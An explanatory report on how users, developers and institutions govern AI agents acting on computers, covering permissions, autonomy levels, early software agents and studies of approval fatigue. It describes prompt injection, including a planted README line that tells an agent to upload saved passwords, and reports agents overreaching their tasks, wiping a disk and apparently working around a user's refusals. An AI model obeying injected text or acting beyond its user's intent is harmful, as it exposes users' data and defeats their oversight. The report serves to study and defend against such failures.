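# How users and institutions govern and perceive AI agents that act on their computers

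## What an agent on a computer is and where its authority comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal that a person has set. Asked to arrange a meeting, an agent opens the calendar, finds a free hour and writes to the other people, whereas a chatbot gives advice on how to do it. A computer-use agent works a computer as a person would, through its screen, files, browser or command line (where one types instructions to the machine). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Agents edit files, send messages and spend money, usually on machines and accounts that their maker does not own. The user, the user's employer, the websites involved and the state all have some claim to decide what an agent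 may do without asking.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence, and Anthropic's a model that directs its own steps and use of tools. For questions of control, the useful distinction is between systems that advise and systems that act. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, excluding systems that only write instructions for a human to follow. Staufer and colleagues include an agent in their index only if it reliably makes at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program or function) without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer as well as read them.

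### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's agent for programmers. In its example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to the README, the text file that introduces a software project.

Codex first assembles a long text called the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs commands on the user's machine), a note on which folders Codex may write to and when to ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's sentence. Codex sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it returns a request to run a command that prints the README, because the model produces only text and cannot open the file itself. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends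 the longer prompt back. The model's next request might be to write the diagram into the file. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place. A single such turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Agents that work through the screen follow the same cycle, but they receive a screenshot instead of the file's contents and simulate a click or tap instead of issuing the command.

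Other software can step in after the model requests an action and before the action runs, and many controls on agents work at that point. The cycle also lets strangers influence the agent, because whatever it fetches comes back to the model as text in the same prompt as the user's request. Suppose the README contains a sentence telling its reader to upload the user's saved passwords. If the model acts on that sentence, the README has worked as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. Codex labels the items in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should carry, but these labels only influence the model and don't guarantee what it will do. In 2025, security researchers found that the content of a malicious web page could act as commands to Comet, Perplexity's agent browser, as Staufer and colleagues report.

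### Inherited rights

An operating system such as Windows or Linux attaches rights to user accounts. A program that a person starts normally runs under that person's account, and the system checks what the account may do without distinguishing commands the person typed from commands a model generated. An agent started this way can therefore open, change or delete whatever its user can. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a December 2025 essay on a personal blog, states that agents on people's own machines generally inherit the user's full privileges, and that people rarely share such privileges even with other people they trust.

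An agent working in the user's browser also inherits access to any account the browser is already signed in to, such as a mailbox, a shop or a bank. It can capture anything on the screen, including private messages.

Ordinary desktop programs often have the same rights as an agent, but their built-in functions limit how they use them. The operating system would let many word processors delete the family photographs, but they don't, because their programmers gave them no function for doing so. Anyone who knows what a word processor is for can roughly predict what it will do. An agent isn't limited in this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's command-line agent, the agent can help with anything the user can do from the command line. What it does depends on the request, the model and whatever text it encounters along the way, so it may use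 rights that a word processor never would. The blog essay cites a Reddit post in which a user reports that a Google agent wiped an entire disk by mistake. This is a single anecdote, but such a mistake requires only that the agent run under an account with the right to delete files.

Phones are stricter. An Android app must declare, in a file packaged with it, which sensitive functions it will use, and an app that has not declared text messaging cannot send a text. This suits a program with a fixed purpose. But nobody can predict which functions an agent will need if it is supposed to take on any task, so its list would have to include nearly all of them.

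The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that proposes meeting dates, for example, would get access to the calendar but not the tax folder. One way to apply this principle is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. A sandboxed agent might be able to edit one project's folder but not reach the rest of the disk. The sandbox in Codex, however, covers only the built-in tool that runs commands, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for 9 of the 30 agents they studied, but the true number may be higher because they relied on public documents and did not test the products.

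Other controls leave the agent's access in place but govern when the agent may use it. A permission request is a message in which the agent's software asks a person to allow or deny an action before it happens, such as "Send this email to eleven people?" A standing rule is an instruction set in advance that applies to every later action of a kind, such as "always allow reading the calendar," "ask before sending mail," or "never delete anything." How firm a rule is depends on what enforces it. For a user who wants an agent to draft emails but never send them, the blog essay recommends withholding the ability to send rather than trusting the agent to comply.

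### Five levels of autonomy, by the user's role

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment; the better-known levels of driving automation descend from that scale. For AI agents, the scale that has become popular comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after what is left for the user to do. It illustrates how the levels differ by applying each to the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

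| Level | User's role | How the example task goes | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research and does most of it; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both work from a plan the user can edit; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | The user can take over the agent's work at any point, and both see progress |
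| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to pursue | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back for passwords, or for a yes to a format it has already picked | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set beforehand |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log | An emergency off switch |

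The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row, which reflects Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each step. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to act and depends on the tools available. A program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the scale, adds that designers can decide whether a human must approve an action, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself, so a sent email can't be retrieved even if the agent asked before sending it.

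As of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues (Feng among them) placed ordinary chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business agents often ran at L3 to L5 once a company had deployed them. Some command-line agents asked permission before editing files or running commands, whereas several browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. A single product can also cover most of the scale. ChatGPT's agent answers questions and takes actions on websites through the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

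Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, and to renew them whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. But they also write that an L4 agent that can earn money by itself after one click of approval has risks similar to those of an L5 agent that needs no click, which is a reason for caution about the levels. At L4, a person is asked for approval but may not read the request. The scale also doesn't account for an employer or a bank that might want a say in what the agent does.

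### What earlier permission screens taught

Well before agents arrived, researchers had studied whether people read such questions. In 2011 anyone installing an app from Google's Android store saw a list of the phone functions the app would use, and could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users through advertisements inside apps, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 percent reported looking at the permissions the last time they installed something. The share was almost the same in the laboratory, where 4 of 24 people looked, another 10 knew about the list but skipped it, and 10 had never noticed it.

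Comprehension was worse. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and 8 of 302 people, about 3 percent, got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half the answers included at least one correct option. On an easier question, whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 people answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The wording was partly to blame. The permission to place calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as understood that it let the app make calls. Five of the 25 both knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority might protect the rest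 by writing reviews.

People also respond less to a warning when they see it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, used brain scans and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The best evidence on behaviour comes from a three-week field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018). Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The students knew they should refuse any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos, and that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. At the start they refused 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always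 looked the same refused 55 percent, while students whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76 percent. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

These students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average and had passed a quiz on which ones to refuse. An agent that asked before every tool call could exceed that daily average within minutes. The resulting loss of attention, called approval fatigue, is a main reason Anthropic and others have looked for substitutes for the permission request.

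Browser developers had also looked for substitutes for permission prompts. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, says that prompts work tolerably for cameras, microphones, location and notifications, where people understand both the use and the possible abuse, but poorly for technical functions they cannot picture. It recommends using, where possible, a control that is already part of the task. For example, a person who picks a file to upload grants access to it by doing so, and needs no separate prompt. This advice is hard to apply to agents because a request to run a line of code is highly technical, and because the file picker relies on a person choosing the file, a step that someone using an agent has delegated.

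### Who decides, when, and what enforces the decision

The Android screen shows why it helps to examine the parts of a control separately. Its enforcement was sound, because an app without the text-message permission could not send texts. But the users who made the decision mostly had not read the list, and they had to decide before the app had done anything that would give the list a meaning. Any arrangement for governing an agent can likewise fail in how it is enforced, who decides, or when they decide.

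The user, an employer's administrator, the developer who ships the default settings, a website's owner or a regulator may decide whether an agent can take an action. An automated reviewer, which is a model, may also decide this in the user's place. They can decide in advance by setting a standing rule, or at the moment of action by answering a permission request. Someone who decides only afterwards, when reading the activity log (the record of what an agent did, when, and on whose authority), can only undo the damage or assign blame.

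How strong a rule is depends on how it is enforced. If "Never email anyone outside the company" is a sentence in the agent's prompt, it holds only as long as the model complies, and a prompt injection may be enough to defeat it. If the rule is fixed code in the mail server, the server blocks the message whatever the model produces. Engineers call this deterministic enforcement, because the code gives the same answer to the same action every time. The drawback is that the server also blocks outside emails the user wants to send.

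## How people judged programs that act for them, from 1990s software agents to language-model agents

In 1993, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory built one agent for sorting email and another for scheduling meetings, and users could already set rules for how far an agent might act alone. Programs like these started a dispute among software designers that lasted through the decade. The arrival of language-model agents has since settled some of those disagreements and made others more pressing.

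### Maes's case for agents that learn

In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) began by criticizing direct manipulation, in which people point at objects on the screen and move them. It requires users to start every task and watch every event, which seemed too much to ask of the growing number of untrained users. The agents of the time didn't solve this. Some followed rules that users wrote themselves, so users had to notice that an agent could help, write the rules in an abstract language and keep them up to date. Others relied on knowledge that took engineers a great deal of work to enter by hand and did not adapt to individual users' habits.

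The MIT agents learned from the user's actions. Each time the user dealt with an email, the mail agent stored a description of the message (who sent it, the words in its subject line, whether the user had replied) and what the user did with it. When a new message came in, the agent looked up the most similar past cases, perhaps five of them, and predicted the action that those cases best supported. It also computed its confidence in the prediction, which was high when the closest past cases agreed and low when they conflicted or when the agent had stored few cases like the new one.

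The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. If the agent's confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, it made a suggestion. If its confidence passed the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report that the user could open at any time. For example, if a user set the do-it threshold at 0.6 for filing a message and 0.95 for declining a meeting, an agent with a confidence of 0.8 in both actions would file the message but only suggest declining the meeting. Maes and Kozierok expected users to set higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse.

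In a 1994 article, summarised in the Brandeis University course notes *Agents*, Maes separated the problem of competence (how an agent learns when and how to help) from the problem of trust (how a user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it). Maes expected trust to come with time. Because the agent began with almost no knowledge and improved slowly, its user could gradually work out how it made decisions. The agent could also justify a suggestion by pointing to earlier times the user had done the same thing. Maes and Kozierok thought it was probably a bad idea to give people a sophisticated, autonomous agent from the start.

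Maes and Kozierok tested the scheduling agent with simulated users. Seven agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and came to make mostly correct predictions. They had high confidence in most of the correct predictions and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones, which is necessary for the thresholds to work. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent and the agents to learn more slowly from them. The test also couldn't show whether a person would come to trust the agent.

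In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, Maes said that users of the MIT systems decided whether an agent could act and how confident it had to be first. They could also give it "soft" rules, which it might override as it learned, and "hard" rules, which it could not. Maes thought it important that users have control, or at least always feel they have it. The two differ, because users can feel in control even when the controls do nothing.

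### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which users take quick, small, reversible actions and see the results at once. He and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman argued mostly by demonstration. One display plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The limit was 25 days, and anyone looking at the screen could see that many cases had taken longer. Some dots formed odd lines that looked like a bug, but clicking on them showed that they came from drug raids, after which a whole group had entered the system on one day and received treatment plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program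 an agent to anticipate patterns that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

Shneiderman's deeper argument was that people will take responsibility for what a computer does only if they can see what is happening and predict what their actions will produce. In an emergency, pilots and nuclear control room operators tend to switch off an automatic system if they are unsure what it will do, even when it might have helped. A press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, summarised this side of the debate as the view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

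Maes replied that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the controls are. Maes wouldn't repair a car engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. Maes also argued that computers had changed. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner had put it, but the web changed constantly and nobody could show all of it on a screen. People hire assistants when they have too much to do, and Maes expected them to delegate to software for the same reason.

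One of Maes's examples, Kasbah, closely resembled a modern shopping agent. A student who wanted to sell a CD could tell a Kasbah agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and lower the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. The student left the haggling to the agent but controlled the price through a limit set beforehand. Maes's group had tried Kasbah with 200 people.

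When asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said that it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing, so the MIT group worked on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting a web page that the user didn't care about, would do little harm. Much of her disagreement with Shneiderman came from this choice of tasks. She also thought that he designed for professionals with well-organised data, while the MIT group designed for people who used the web a few hours a week.

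Maes and Shneiderman ended closer than the debate's title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted learning software "below the table", out of the user's sight, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable, just as a car engine adjusts itself to the temperature and fuel mixture while the driver only turns the key. Neither presented figures on what ordinary users wanted, although Shneiderman called for studies of real people doing real tasks.

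### Norman on control, Lanier on what agents do to people

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997, first published in 1994), Donald Norman, who studied how people use technology, expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. He thought people would accept agents only if they felt in control of them. For that, he wrote, users must be able to find out what an agent has done, trace its actions back and undo them. Private matters must stay private, and the agent must get explicit permission before doing anything expensive or unwanted. Norman added that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

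Norman also expected that people would at first want to hear about every action, but that full reports would annoy them once they trusted the agent. They would still want the reports to be available, just as people like to be able to check their bank statements though they seldom find an error.

In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejected the idea of software agents. He argued that a program becomes an agent only through its user's attitude, when people defer to it because someone has told them it is smart. He thought they then begin to see the program as a person and themselves as something like the program, and eventually limit what they do to what its categories can represent. His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners took notes in awkward ways to suit its features and so made it look smart.

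Better agents wouldn't answer this objection, because Lanier thought the harm came from users' deference. Lanier did accept one remedy, letting users see and edit the program's assumptions about them and its actions, but thought such a program was no longer an agent. In the 1997 debate, Maes replied that people who never fix their cars do learn nothing about cars, but are free to learn something else. This addresses the loss of skills but not Lanier's worry that people will limit their wishes to fit the software, which Lanier supported with anecdotes rather than measurements.

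### Why people disliked the Office Assistant

Millions of people met the idea of a software assistant through the Office Assistant, a cartoon paperclip soon known as Clippy, which Microsoft introduced in Office 97. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on the product, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that customers wrote in asking for features that Office already had. Most workplaces had one person who knew the software and whom everyone else asked, and Microsoft wanted to build that person's help into Office. The Assistant answered questions typed in plain English, offered tips based on what the user was doing, and displayed routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file.

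The Office Assistant advised far more than it acted, so it was hardly an agent by the definition used here. People hated it even though its mistakes only distracted them and didn't damage their files. A user who typed "Dear" and a name at the top of a page got an offer of help with writing a letter, and accepting the offer opened a complicated series of option screens. Sinofsky calls this prompt "the mistake". Nass, in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* (2010), attributes the hatred to the Assistant's bad manners, since it repeated the offer however often the user had refused it and never learned anyone's name or preferences.

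Microsoft's researchers had designed a more restrained assistant. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes a prototype that estimated both what help a user might need and how likely the user was to welcome an interruption. A slider let users set how readily it offered help, much like Maes's tell-me threshold. Suggestions appeared in a small window that didn't interrupt typing and went away with an apology if the user ignored it. In Office 97, however, the researchers' statistical models worked only when a user asked for help, and a simpler set of rules decided when to pop up with tips. The researchers had feared that this would distract people. Sinofsky is less sure that their method would have saved the product, because Office had too many commands for the software of the time to guess well what someone was trying to do. Office 97 shipped without the slider, so its reception doesn't show whether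 the researchers' design would have succeeded.

Early test users often praised the paperclip, according to Sinofsky, while technical users wanted to turn it off at once. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a thesis on the paperclip. Some users found it helpful and even entertaining, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. Swartz blamed both the concept and its execution, and concluded that an assistant should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette. Microsoft (2001) announced that the next version of Office would have the Assistant off by default. People kept joking about the paperclip, and Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Failures*, propose that its memes became a way of criticising later digital assistants.

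Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose earlier work had helped inspire the Assistant, also tried to repair its reputation. In his version, the paperclip asked whether its answer had helped. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry, opened an email of complaint to Microsoft and urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed this to 25 people and reports that they loved it, although the help was no better than before. A demonstration to 25 people is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may like an assistant that is no use to them, so surveys of an assistant's popularity may not measure its usefulness.

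### Willingness, trust and the final decision

Survey questions about agents easily conflate three attitudes: whether people would use an agent, whether they think it competent, and whether they want to keep the final decision. Norman's remarks on aircraft show that people can hold one of these attitudes without another. Airliners could already take off, navigate and fly under automatic control, and passengers boarded them willingly, but most of them, Norman included, would not have flown without a pilot.

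A person can have different views about giving a single office task to an agent. A shop manager may be glad to have an agent draft replies to customers, doubt that it gets refunds right, and want to be the one who presses "send". A more accurate agent will remove the wish to press "send" if it comes only from the doubt about refunds, but not if it comes from knowing that customers will blame the shop for whatever the email says. A poll that asks only whether people would "trust an AI agent" with their email can't be used to tell these cases apart. If the firm commissioning the poll sells agents, it also has a reason to prefer the wording that gets the most enthusiastic answers.

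Surveys are more informative when they ask about particular tasks and how much human involvement people want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford study of the US workforce, drew on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. Using both groups makes sense because workers know which decisions they want to keep, while experts are better placed to judge what an agent can do. Even so, survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour. Someone who wants to approve every payment may still tire of the requests and start approving them without checking.

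### Which objections survived

People now instruct language-model agents in ordinary sentences, which has resolved earlier doubts about how users would tell an agent what to do. Norman found none of the methods available in 1994 satisfactory, and Shneiderman counted natural language among the failures because products that let people question a database or spreadsheet in English had disappeared from the market. The MIT agents could learn only tasks that a user repeated often, whereas a language-model agent can attempt a task that its user has never done. Maes's 1995 view that researchers might never build agents with common-sense knowledge now looks far too pessimistic.

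This breadth removed the slow start that Maes had relied on to build trust. A command-line agent can do nearly everything its user can do on its first day, before the user has any idea how it makes decisions, which is the kind of introduction Maes and Kozierok advised against. The MIT agents could also point to the stored cases that had produced a suggestion, whereas a language model explains its action by generating more text, which may not match what produced the action.

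Agents' mistakes can also do more harm now. In 1995, according to the Elon University collection, Maes said that agents would always make mistakes, and she accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for being able to delegate. That was easy to accept when a mistake meant an unwanted web page, but it is much harder when an agent can delete files or spend money. Shneiderman's demand for predictability is therefore a stronger objection to today's agents than it was to Maes's. The compromise of hiding the learning beneath the interface doesn't help much either, because a language-model agent's choices take effect in the user's own files and mailbox.

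Designers have adopted much of Norman's list, including permission before costly actions and a record of what the agent did. The list depends on people considering a request before granting it, and the Android and security-warning experiments give reason to doubt that they do. Some actions also can't be undone. Norman also worried about agents that arrive inside email, search the recipient's records and send back what they find, perhaps after asking permission for something more innocent. Lanier predicted that advertisers would bribe or hack the agents people relied on for information. Prompt injection has made versions of both threats feasible.

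Lanier's remedy has become easier to apply. Users of many agents can now read and change the standing instructions and inspect the log. The programs still work as agents, so user control is compatible with autonomy, contrary to Lanier's view. It is still unclear whether people who never look at the instructions or the log are narrowing their own wishes to suit the software.

Maes thought that people should answer for their agents as they would for any other software they run. Shneiderman countered with an example from the second debate, where Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was taking photographs with it at the time, and nearly all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among the owner, who hadn't explained the camera, the colleague, who pressed the button, and perhaps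 the manufacturer, whose design gave no warning. When an agent follows a prompt injection, the stranger who wrote the text is also partly to blame.

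## How software developers understand agents and answer their permission requests

Programmers were the first to use language-model agents on a large scale, and most of the evidence on how people answer the agents' permission requests comes from them. Their task is easier than the one Android users faced in 2011, because a coding agent asks about one command just before running it, and a programmer can often work out what the command does.

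In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a survey to study how software developers answer agents' permission requests. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of whom worked in Sweden, and then based the survey on the recurring answers. They found interviewees partly through professional contacts, and the 115 survey respondents through industry contacts, Reddit and social networks. Only 107 respondents answered the permission questions, because the survey ended early for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking permission. All participants were unpaid volunteers, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts of their work instead of observing it.

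### Understanding and doubt

In the survey, 73.0 percent of respondents said they fully understood what their agent did, and 24.3 percent said they partly understood it. Yet 62.6 percent had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. At least 41 of the 115 respondents must therefore have both claimed full understanding and reported doubt.

The interviews suggest that both can be true because developers understood what they could inspect, such as the changed files, but were less sure how the agent chose its steps, when it would ask permission or where their data went. One said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims". Another could not tell what instructions the helper agents started by their agent were following. Almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, a far larger share than in the survey. Salerno and colleagues warn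 that people tend to overrate their own understanding, and an interviewer's questions may expose gaps that a tick box does not.

To find out what an agent had done, 73.9 percent of respondents reviewed its changes by hand, and 67.0 percent read its logs or its reasoning trace, the commentary that a model produces as it works. When an agent requests permission, however, developers must judge the action before there are any changes to review. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result and got another.

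### What developers read and what they allow

Fewer than half of respondents (47.7 percent) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some said they focused on one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8 percent) or the command or title (25.2 percent).

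On another question, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying they read carefully. They may have meant that they look closely at requests that seem dangerous and approve the rest. Other answers fit this explanation, since 76.6 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Some (30.8 percent) said they were more careful at work than on their own projects.

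A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Interviewees blamed deadlines, the number of requests and how familiar the requests had become. One, who sometimes bypassed permission requests, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The survey also asked what people would allow:

| Request or setting | Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
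|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| Work in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| Access with a clearly limited scope | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
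| Root access (full control of the machine) | Would never allow | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never allow | 23.4% |

Fewer than a quarter ruled out deletion, although it sounds like the most destructive item. This is possibly because programmers often keep backups and use Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, so they can recover many deleted files. They can't take back a password once it has left the machine. Opening a password file is also read-only access, so a permission screen that sorts requests only into "read" and "write" would put it in the category that almost everyone is happy to allow. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether an action can be undone and how.

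A second survey suggests that people apply their limits less strictly in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. Developers were more careful with the riskiest types. For reading secrets and other sensitive files, 21 percent often approved without close review, compared with 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

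Developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably take the same care when approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that code stays on the screen for inspection, whereas developers answering a permission request have to predict a command's effects, which may never show up in the code. They also accept that a quick approval can be reasonable when the command is familiar and harmless.

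### What an agent may do and what the user meant

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects. Another developer gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and rewritten the README. Neither agent broke a permission rule, but both cases are overreach, which means an action beyond what the user's task called for, whether or not the action was meant to help.

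Salerno and colleagues therefore separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. In the first example, the permission covered the whole workspace, and only the request limited the agent to one project. Fixed code can keep an agent inside a folder, but it can't identify which changes there the user wanted. The developer could have granted access to only that project, but would then have had to set new limits for every task.

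Developers can also be unsure whether an agent has respected a refusal, as one interviewee was when using Codex to fix a fault. The interviewee turned down several requests, and after a while Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that it may not have bypassed anything, because agents commonly look for another way to finish a task when a user blocks the first.

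They propose letting users refuse either one action or a whole approach. An agent told "Don't read my password file" could obey and still find the password in an old log. "Don't do anything that needs my password" rules out the log as well. Users sometimes want the narrower refusal because they still want the agent to finish the job, just without the sensitive file. The broader refusal is harder to enforce. Software can block access to a named file, but recognising every action that depends on a password takes judgement.

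Approvals are also hard to interpret. A user may click "approve" because they are tired, and an agent that learned from its user's approvals, as Maes's mail agent learned from how its user filed mail, could mistake those clicks for a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of such a preference.

### Oversight before, during and after the work

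Developers also supervise agents in ways other than answering permission requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Before handing over a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then plan the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They can watch the agent work and step in, and they review the result when it finishes.

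The interviewees rarely watched the agents work. The researchers suspect that the agents finished small tasks too quickly for watching to seem worthwhile. Developers talked most about the final review, where they had begun to take shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a true account of its work, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

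A year later, more developers reported stepping in during the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52.3 percent checked the finished result, and 50.5 percent set limits beforehand. But 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little monitoring. The questions may explain some of the change, since a person who occasionally stops an agent can tick "interrupt" without routinely watching it. Many developers would like something between constant requests and none. *Hedwig* (2026), by Shukla and colleagues, reports that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at important milestones.

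People who rely on tests to check an agent's code can miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch, although participants had been warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such mistakes. In 79 percent of those failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

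Most of them had checked something beyond the required tests. Often the check could not have exposed the mistake, for example when they reran the task's own example or asked the same agent whether its code was right. In five cases, participants produced output that revealed the mistake but didn't notice the mistake. The tasks were short and artificial and involved no permission requests, but the results give reason to doubt developers who say they reviewed an agent's work and were satisfied.

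### Growing skill or growing complacency

Unlike surveys, usage records can show how behaviour changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent.

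Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, a law requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people accept this conclusion, so it matters whether other evidence supports it.

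Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical instruction from an expert in the task led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Apparently, people who know their subject can delegate more work and still get good results. However, Claude rated the users' expertise, partly by whether they tended to correct it, so the measure partly reflects skill in supervision. The study didn't cover approvals.

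According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission requests (Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 percent) but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. They may be saving their attention for decisions about the direction of the work, where they have more to contribute.

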